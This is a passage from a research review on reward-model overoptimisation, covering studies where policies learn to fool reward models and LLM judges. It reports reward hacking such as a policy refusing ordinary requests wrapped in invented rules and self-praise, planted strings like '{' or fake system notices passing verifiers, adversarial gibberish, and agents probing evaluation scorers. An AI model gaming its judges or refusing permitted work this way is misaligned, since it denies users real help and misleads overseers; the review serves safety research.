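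This check has the advantage of using labels from real people, but it can detect only errors on which the two reward models differ. The same pool of annotators labelled the data for both, so if those annotators tended to prefer confident answers, both models would overrate confidence and their scores would rise together.

### Size is not breadth

In both experiments, larger reward models withstood more optimisation. This supports the optimists' view, although a larger network hasn't necessarily learned from a wider range of text. Size and breadth are related, since a larger network can retain more of its training text, including facts that appear only a few times. But it can also fit the preference data more closely and carry out more computation on each response. Any of these three effects could lower β, and the last two don't depend on the breadth of pretraining.

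A direct test would pretrain several networks of the same size on text of different breadth, fine-tune them on the same preference data, optimise the same policy against each, and compare the peaks in true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues' networks can't provide this test because they differed only in random seed and were pretrained on text from the same web collection.

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* trains reward models on preference pairs built from the beginnings and endings of web documents, without human labels. Training on only 11 million tokens of mathematical web text steadily raised scores on two versions of RewardBench, for base models of several families and sizes. So more text can improve a reward model without making it larger. However, the text was narrow rather than broad, and RewardBench measures how well a model ranks fixed responses, not how much optimisation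 it withstands.

### Errors that the gold model shares

Gao and colleagues' gold model and the reward models they tested all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors. The paper lists correlation between reward models as a reason its results might not carry over to human raters.

Suppose optimisation raises a reward model's score by 3 points. One point is real improvement, one comes from an error that the gold model shares, and one comes from an error that it doesn't. The gold reward rises by 2 points, twice the real improvement. With further optimisation, the responses become half a point worse than at the start, while the shared error grows to 3 points. The gold reward is now up by 2.5 points, so the experimenter sees no overoptimisation.

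This could also distort comparisons between reward models of different sizes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter reward model resembled the 6-billion-parameter gold model much more than the 3-million-parameter one did. It could therefore have reproduced more of the gold model's judgements, including any that a thoughtful person would reject. Some of the fall in β might then occur because larger reward models resemble the gold model more, not because they judge better. Imitating human raters is probably harder than imitating a network with the same design and pretraining.

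### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Most recent experiments use judges instead of scalar reward models. *Think-RM* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect more from judges, arguing that writing out an explanation first lets them draw on what the pretrained model already knows, and so cope better with scarce data and unfamiliar inputs. If that were enough, the judges that rank responses most accurately would also train the best policies.

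Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that better judges often don't withstand more optimisation. They built judges for creative writing from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and labelled examples to train judges that answered at once. Each judge then compared pairs of responses from a policy in training, and the policy learned to write more like the winners.

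The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels on a fixed set of responses more often than the judges that answered immediately did. But the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as measured by a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Sometimes a reasoning judge taken from partway through its training also produced a better policy than a later, more accurate version of the same judge.

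In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a judge's size was a more reliable guide than its accuracy. Larger judges brought substantial benefits, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A developer whose policy outgrows its judge therefore gives up some of the quality a larger judge could have provided. But the results depend on the gold evaluator, and a limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. According to the paper, the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected an earlier submission.

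A less accurate judge may train a better policy because accuracy on fixed responses doesn't cover the responses that appear later in training. Another possible reason is how the training algorithm uses scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that draws several responses to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. If all the responses get the same score, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

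One study compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Training on the ratings still produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings had fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more prompts. Most of the improvements were small, and some could reflect errors shared by the judge and the final grader, a larger model from the same OpenAI family.

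Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand the same amount of optimisation, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. That might still hold among reward models of the same design. When the designs differ, a developer can't use a reward model's accuracy to predict how much optimisation it will withstand.

### Judges that reason before scoring

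Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, reached what looks like the opposite result about reasoning. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, scored responses from 0 to 9. They used its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

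As in earlier work, when the judges didn't reason, most policies ended with the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern when β shrinks without reaching zero, and these results show it in much newer models.

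With reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. On a graph, these reasoning judges appear to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the responses. The most successful policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about self-improvement. It surrounded the refusal with invented rules and praise for its own answer, which led the gold judge to give it high scores. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 responses they checked, and it still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it.

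The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's creative writing with that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and preferred the policy's about 90% of the time. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. But another 8-billion-parameter policy, trained against a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 86% on those prompts, also with deceptive responses. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

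Further experiments show where the high gold scores came from. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed responses, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
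| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | keeps rising |

Agreement doesn't distinguish the judges whose policies kept gaining from the rest. The last two both learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. They had probably learned its blind spots along with its good judgement, so a policy that fooled the small judge fooled the large one too. This is an extreme form of the shared-error problem, and only reading the responses revealed it.

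The third row may also explain the disagreement with Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges were likewise trained by reinforcement learning and often produced worse policies. But the two studies also differ in their tasks and training methods, which could explain the disagreement instead.

The policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b was about a fifteenth of its size and had never trained against it. A judge much larger than the policy therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and a policy stronger than its judge should be able to find overrated responses at least as easily.

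### When only the policy grows

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the policy rather than the judge. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the model was given an image and a question and had to decide whether to answer or refuse on safety grounds. Simple rules determined the rewards for this task.

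One reward checked only the form of the response and favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added keywords for details of the image. Yao and colleagues then had a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judge which responses were reward hacking, meaning they earned reward without doing the task properly.

| Policy size | Form only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
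|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less under every reward, although policies of every size could exploit the rules. A better reward helped about as much as a much larger policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy with the answer keywords hacked less than the 32-billion-parameter one without them. Adding the image check slightly increased hacking at every size, because a policy could satisfy it by mentioning objects without understanding the picture. On a separate chart task, where a language model checked the evidence instead, the extra check lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%.

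So a stronger policy doesn't always exploit a weak reward more. Perhaps the larger policies already did the task well, so training pushed them to change less. The hacking labels came from a model in the policies' own family, which limits the result. Even at 32 billion parameters, 55% of responses under the form-only reward were worse than before reinforcement learning. The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that rewarded one exact refusal phrase, going from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters cut hacking from 67% to 46% with DAPO but made almost no difference with RLOO.

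### The judge's ability or the gap

When a policy becomes more capable than its judge, problems might come from the gap in capability, in which case a weak judge would be good enough for a weaker policy. Or they might come from the judge's own weaknesses, whichever policy it scores. Wang tried to separate these explanations by pairing two small policies with judges of different strengths.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters that solved school mathematics problems. Most of the judges had between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and output a verdict of yes or no. None of the judges was specially trained for this task.

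Wang measured a judge's initial ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. Wang then set a passing score for each judge so that 80% of correct solutions passed at the start, and tracked how many wrong ones passed during training. The results for the smaller policy, which initially solved 33% of test problems, were as follows.

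| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers passed at the start | Wrong answers passed, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

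Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and the policy trained with it kept more of its ability. But no judge made the policy noticeably better at mathematics, whereas in Gao and colleagues' curves true quality rises before it falls. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the judges caused this lack of improvement, because the same training recipe raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points when it was rewarded for correct answers. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even when rewarded for correct answers.

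The wrong solutions that passed were mostly fluent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

To compare the two explanations, Wang measured the gap between judge and policy as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The gap is 1.69 − (−0.71), or 2.4, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, and about 1.5 for the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy. If the gap determined how long a judge withstands optimisation, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, it was about 3.5 times quicker to reach the point where it accepted half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected.

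A second pair of combinations showed the same pattern. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC let fewer wrong answers through in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Still, Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Each result comes from two to four training runs, and an AI model did all the computations and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

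The table also contains something close to the missing experiment on pretraining. The three largest judges come from different developers and are nearly the same size, but the share of wrong answers they passed ranged from 47% to 89%, so size doesn't explain the difference. Pretraining text is an obvious candidate, but the judges also differ in their instruction training, and pretraining on a lot of mathematics helps a judge with mathematics problems even if the pretraining wasn't broad.

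Wang tested only one pairing in which the policy was larger than the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge no sooner than it had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. But the small judge could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, compared with 61% for the policy, so the two were almost equal in ability. Wang also cites a 2026 study in which Kenton and colleagues did use a judge weaker than the policy. They found that hacking gets worse with such a judge, and that weakening the judge further speeds it up. This result fits both explanations, because a weaker judge widens the gap with the policy and also makes more errors of its own.

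## Whether a policy reaches the inputs that fool its reward model

An error in a reward model does harm only if the policy produces an output that the reward model misjudges. Optimists can therefore accept that every reward model overrates some outputs and still expect training to go well, as long as policies rarely produce those outputs. A policy can produce one by chance while sampling, or a search can find one.

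### Random gibberish and chosen gibberish

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. The gibberish their search found averaged 34 points in one version of the attack and 44 in another, compared with 17 for GPT-5's answers and about −3 for random gibberish.

Random gibberish and the overrated strings are both unlike anything in preference data, but the reward model gave random gibberish low scores, much as Millidge expected of a cautious judge. Novelty alone therefore did not fool it. The overrated strings must be a tiny share of all gibberish, and finding them took optimisation against the score. An earlier search by Kwa and colleagues against another reward model found only a mildly overrated sequence, so a failed search is weak evidence that a reward model has no large errors.

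For this reward model, the result refutes the strongest of the three claims about pretraining, that no misjudged input scores high. But it doesn't show that ordinary training would find such inputs. Zhang and colleagues designed their search to leave natural language and used no KL penalty, whereas a normal policy starts from fluent prose. Partly garbled prose probably scores worse than clean prose. If so, ordinary training would push the policy away from gibberish before it reached the rare strings that score well.

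### Counting rewarded errors

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a bad habit only if the policy shows the habit and the reward model rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, used this observation to predict, before training, which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each response with the correct answer and passed or failed it, but several judges often passed responses that contained only an opening brace, "{", or the words "Thought process:".

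The measure they call exposure is the expected number of rewarded errors per training step:

exposure = N × p × a.

N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show a given pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer.

The policy wrote 256 responses per step. At the start of one run, 2.13% of them, or about 5.5 per step, merely claimed that the policy's "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, so training initially rewarded about 3.3 of these responses per step. Another 0.59%, or about 1.5 per step, announced that the answer was correct and that certain theorems would prove it. The judge accepted this 90% of the time, so training rewarded about 1.4 of these errors per step. The policy exploited the claim about algorithms first,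 although testing the judge alone would have made the claim about theorems look more worrying.

The next table shows this run and two others with different starting policies.

| Run | Judge | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Rewarded per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim about algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | yes |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim about theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
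| 2 | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim about theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | yes |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | no |
| 3 | Qwen2.5 7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | yes |
| 3 | Qwen2.5 7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | no |

In the second run, the policy wrote the fake system notice more often than the claim about theorems, but the judge accepted the notice only a third as often.

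The policy would hardly ever have produced these patterns on its own, since only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of the 14 in the study. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the policy would have been rewarded for only about 0.03 errors per step (256 × 19/174,760). Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps against the judge that was easiest to fool.

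In the control runs, the policy never reached the judge's serious errors, which supports the optimists. But policies sometimes reach such errors even when nobody has planted patterns for them to find. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a judge of mathematical answers that was very accurate on fixed responses, but a policy learned to fool it during training, and training eventually collapsed.

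### How well the predictions held

Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test responses that used it, were wrong and still passed had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone put that pattern first in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them by the policy's habits alone did so in 2. In 5 runs, neither ranking put it first.

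The acceptance rate was still informative. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern has the higher acceptance rate 94% of the time and the higher exposure 97% of the time. Knowing the policy's habits therefore helps most when a judge has several errors the policy could exploit.

Lyu and colleagues then made predictions before training six further runs, which is more convincing than noticing a relationship afterwards. They planted only two patterns in each run, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

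In another four runs, a fixed rule rejected one pattern, as a developer's patch to the judge might. Exposure predicted the result in three of them. In two of the four, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original. Adversarial training, which teaches a reward model to reject known errors, may have the same weakness.

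The timing also followed a simple rule. If x is the exposure, exploitation began at about step

281 / x^1.03.

An exposure of 3.3 gives a predicted start of exploitation at step 82, compared with step 60 in the run with the claim about algorithms. The exponent is close to 1, so halving a judge's acceptance rate roughly doubles the number of steps before the policy exploits the error. This supports the optimistic view more than the earlier rare-error calculation did, in which reinforcement learning needed perhaps 25% more steps after a hundredfold reduction in bad outputs. That calculation assumed steady drift towards the bad outputs, whereas these policies had to collect several hundred rewards for a pattern before it dominated their outputs.

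The rule gives more than 10,000 steps for the original policy's exposure of 0.03. That number of steps is a guess, because the first pattern to take over in a run always had an exposure of at least 1.9. Lyu and colleagues also never varied the number of responses per step, so it is unclear how the rule applies to commercial developers' much larger training runs.

### Where the predictions failed

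Exposure describes the starting policy, which changes during training. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, one pattern led at first, but the other later overtook it and had replaced it by step 300. In the third run in the table, "Thought process:" began to rise ten steps after "{" did.

These takeovers happen because GRPO reinforces only the responses that score above their group's average. At first, the judges accepted about 22% of responses, so a pattern that they accepted 61% of the time was well above average. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average is close to 61%, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still become more common. Which error the policy exploits first therefore depends on what it already tends to write, but longer training favours the errors that the judge accepts most readily, as sceptics predict. A takeover can happen only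 if the policy still writes the more readily accepted pattern. In the first run in the table, the claim about theorems had disappeared from the policy's responses, so it could not overtake the claim about algorithms.

The same mechanism accounts for the one wrong prediction among the patched judges. The pattern with the highest exposure was the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's responses, so writing the notice earned hardly more than writing an average answer, and the pattern did not spread. Lyu and colleagues propose a corrected score,

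p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the judge's acceptance rate for all of the starting policy's responses. The score is negative for any pattern that the judge accepts less often than average. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, though it also missed the winner in this run.

Exposure also failed to predict exploitation on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. The original policy solved the hard problems 17% of the time and the easy ones 76% of the time. The policy exploited an error in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones, even when a pattern began with more than nine rewarded errors per step.

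With groups of eight responses, the push that GRPO gives to a rewarded response is

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

where q is now the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only one response of the eight, the push is 2.5. If it accepts six, the push on each is 0.54. An error that earns a reward on a problem the policy can't solve thus has several times the effect of the same error among correct answers. This may also be why Yao and colleagues' larger policies exploited faulty rewards less than the smaller ones did.

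The result is less reassuring for novel plans. If a policy has no good plan for shortening hospital waits, for example, most of its rewards will come from plans that only look good, and each of those rewards will have a large effect on the policy.

These predictions concern 14 known patterns and one small policy. Researchers can measure the two factors only for errors they have already thought of, and a more capable policy may find others. The judges were also checking answers against a key, and nobody has tested exposure on a reward model that scores plans.

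### What pretraining can change

Pretraining the judge differently can lower a, the rate at which it accepts a bad pattern, but p is a property of the policy. Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance rates on 471 problems and found that they vary widely.

| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | under 1% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 13% | 37% |
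| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 2% |

The smallest judge, which was trained specifically to check answers, was one of the hardest to fool. Qwen3.6, a 2026 model with 70 times as many parameters, accepted a lone brace as the right answer to most problems. Its base model had surely learned that a brace is not a number, so this is another case where a model's knowledge didn't affect the score it gave. Qwen3.8, also from 2026, never accepted the brace under the same instructions, so not all newer models have this fault. Some of the other judges had different instructions, which may explain part of the variation.

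R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model above it in the table. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93% to 98% but also made it much more likely to accept the two strings. On hard problems, the policy exploited it in all three runs and the DeepSeek model in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports the same contrast between these two judges, with the fine-tuned one compromised and the original stable. The judge became easier to fool during fine-tuning, after pretraining, which is also when the one-word answers grew stranger.

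Pretraining could also make some errors easier to reach. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models tend to prefer text that is likely under the base model. A policy with similar pretraining often writes such text, so p and a may be high for the same patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that a common habit appears in 10% of the policy's responses and the reward model wrongly rewards it 10% of the time. With 256 responses per step, that gives about 2.6 rewarded errors per step. A bizarre string that the reward model always overrates, but the policy writes only once in 100,000 responses, gives about 0.0026, a thousandth as many. The common habit is therefore the greater danger early in training, even though the reward model is wrong about it far less often.

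The policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, for example, learned to write lists and long summaries, which are ordinary writing habits taken too far. A developer who worries only about outputs that look nothing like human writing would miss such errors.

A policy can also reach an output that it would never have sampled at the start, if each step toward it earns more reward than the last. Suppose an overrated response combines three habits that each occur independently in 1% of responses. The combination occurs once in a million responses, or about once in 3,900 training steps. If the reward model overrates only the full combination, training will probably never find it. If it overrates each habit separately, each appears two or three times per step, and training can make them common one after another until the combination is common too.

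The refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge, with their invented rules and self-praise, may have developed in this way, but Liu and colleagues didn't trace the steps. If the refusals did develop this way, the number of bad outputs in the off-distribution region matters less than whether the policy can reach them through steps that each raise its score.

### Whether an agent has to seek high scores

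The discussion so far has assumed that the policy has no aim of its own and that training only strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. A more capable agent might work out what its reward model overrates and aim for it, like the planner in Jenner's example. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent will do this only if developers give it the wrong kind of motivation.

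Turner criticised designs in which an AI system's purpose is to find plans that an evaluator rates as highly as possible. Such a system has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, whatever the evaluator is meant to measure. He was about 95% confident that developers won't train an evaluator that is secure against a system of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't manage it even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the system.

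He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that irrelevant things, such as his mother's attraction to the gym teacher, affect her ratings, so he works less and spends more time near the teacher. With enough intelligence, he might find a meaningless string of symbols that she would rate a million times higher than any real work. The second child can also misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that fool him, since they wouldn't get any work done.

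An AI system that wanted hospital patients to get treatment sooner could also approve the referral plan by mistake. But unlike a system that wanted a high score, it wouldn't search for the description of the plan that best hides the missing patients.

Turner also pointed out that people manage with imperfect values because they don't search every possible plan for the one they would rate highest. They think of a few, and their values influence which ones. Someone who cares about learning avoids situations that would distract them, and an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would similarly avoid lines of thought likely to deceive it.

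Turner's criticism does not cover the use of scores in training. He expects rewards to shape an agent's habits without necessarily making the agent want rewards. If he is right, a reward model with large errors could still train an agent with good values, as long as the errors don't affect training much. Their effect depends on how often the policy encounters them, which exposure measures. Training selects for overrated outputs even when nothing suggests that the policy was searching for them, as with the policy that learned to write "{".

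One alignment researcher made a similar reply to Turner, arguing that any capable agent's plans are the product of strong selection, and that if the selection is for something slightly wrong, the plans will be wrong too. Suppose developers want an agent to value diamonds but mistakenly reward it for a plan that produces pictures of diamonds. The agent may come to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability, without trying to fool anyone. Considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself either, because the process that produced them matters.

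Turner answered that small flaws in an agent's values needn't be disastrous, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search over all plans. His critic agreed that an agent could lose a small part of a value without harm, but worried about agents that had learned the wrong value altogether. The critic also thought an evaluator could be good enough that the agent couldn't exploit its errors. Broad pretraining might provide such an evaluator, though Turner's 90% estimate implies that he would be surprised if it did.

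Another commenter objected that explicit planning is sometimes unavoidable. An agent making a novel plan often has no human behaviour to copy and no chance to practise by trial and error, so it has to imagine the consequences of its options and choose by some learned score. The commenter was fairly optimistic, comparing overoptimisation to overfitting and suggesting that an agent could guard against it by tracking the uncertainty of the learned score. Like Millidge's cautious judge, such an agent is protected only if the uncertainty is high where the score is wrong.

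Even if a policy tries to write good plans, best-of-n sampling favours those the reward model overrates, because the developer picks the plan with the highest score. Turner's argument is about what the agent searches for, so it doesn't apply when the developer does the searching.

Some current agents investigate their evaluators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside review of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, but this is not evidence about a learned reward model.

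## Whether the remaining errors can be detected or corrected in time

Optimists can accept that a reward model will keep some large errors and still expect training to go well if something stops the policy from exploiting them. The most direct safeguard is to give low scores to outputs whose reward estimates are uncertain. Developers can also search for errors and train the reward model on them, collect new labels as the policy changes, or train a critic to point out flaws in the policy's outputs. Some of these remedies rely on knowledge the base model gained in pretraining, and others compensate for gaps in that knowledge.

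### Scoring low when unsure

A reward model's score can be uncertain for two reasons. People may disagree about which of two answers is better, and more data won't resolve that. Or the preference data may contain too few answers like the one being scored, which labeling more of them would fix. Only this second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, is a reason to distrust a high score.

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and see how much their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two ways of turning this disagreement into caution. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted scoring uses

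average score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The next table applies both to plans for the hospital, with invented scores from three reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Plan | Scores | Average | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening clinics | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Harder referrals, if one reward model overrates them | 5, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.3 |
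| Harder referrals, if all three overrate them | 4.8, 5, 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| A good plan unlike any in the data | 0, 3, 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one reward model overrates the harder referrals, both methods rank that plan below the evening clinics, whereas a plain average would choose it. If all three overrate them, neither method helps, because the models share the same error and so show no uncertainty.

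The last row shows how caution can rule out a good plan. Even if the unfamiliar plan is really worth 3, twice as much as the evening clinics, both methods reject it because the reward models disagree about it. If this happens to most good novel plans, the policy will learn to propose only familiar ones.

Jenner warns that penalising everything unfamiliar gives an agent an unintended reason to keep the world from changing much. He still thinks that recognising a strange outcome should be a lot easier than judging it, since people can recognise strange outcomes fairly well.

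### Whether disagreement reveals errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave several copies of a small pretrained language model new random scalar heads and fine-tuned each copy on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries. They found that disagreement among the copies was a poor guide to error.

The first experiment selected training pairs on which the ensemble's reward models disagreed. If disagreement shows where the models need more training data, labels for these pairs should improve them more than labels for random pairs. But after 4,096 labels, this method had no significant advantage over random selection.

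To measure error directly, Gleave and Irving then treated a reward model trained on all the human data as the truth and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from its predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variance in error (0.36²).

The ensemble's confidence was still well calibrated overall. But if it is right on 80% of the pairs where it is 80% confident, we still can't tell which 20% it got wrong, and a cautious score requires that information.

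Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Suppose each member's error on an output is b + e, where b is the same for all members and e varies between them with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average squared error is b² + s², but disagreement between members measures only s. If b is 2 and s is 0.5, the average squared error is 4.25, and disagreement accounts for 0.25 of it, or 6%. If e is normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average only 0.58 below the mean score, so worst-case scoring still overrates the output by 1.42 on average. Adding members would improve the estimate of s but give no information about b.

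Pretraining affects both quantities. It can reduce b by teaching the base model facts that the preference data lacks. But fine-tuning needs few labels partly because each copy stays close to the base model, which also keeps the copies close to one another. Gleave and Irving therefore expect a trade-off between learning from few labels and knowing where the learned scores are unreliable. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that common pretraining limits diversity, though even their ensembles with varied pretraining seeds shared some errors.

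The negative result covers only summaries, and only models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. The correlation was also still rising as the ensemble grew, and Gleave and Irving thought thousands of members might be enough.

### Ensembles under optimisation

Coste and colleagues got much better results, although the members of their ensembles differed only in their random seeds. They repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses, and each ensemble contained five reward models of the same size, between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at least that much.

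With best-of-n sampling, neither worst-case nor uncertainty-weighted scoring showed any overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than single models of that size when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the five models' scores also worked with clean labels, but led to overoptimisation with noisy ones.

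Under reinforcement learning, cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Ensembles probably handle random labelling mistakes better than other kinds of error. A reversed label follows no pattern, so its effect on a reward model depends a good deal on the order of the data and the initial weights, and can differ between members. But a bias that the annotators shared would skew all five members alike, and errors shared with the gold model would again go unnoticed.

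Another experiment may explain why disagreement was useful to Coste and colleagues but not to Gleave and Irving. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a gold reward. It was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to make the two models disagree. Disagreement may therefore be a poor guide to quality among ordinary summaries, like those that Gleave and Irving tested, but a good one once optimisation has pushed some scores to extremes.

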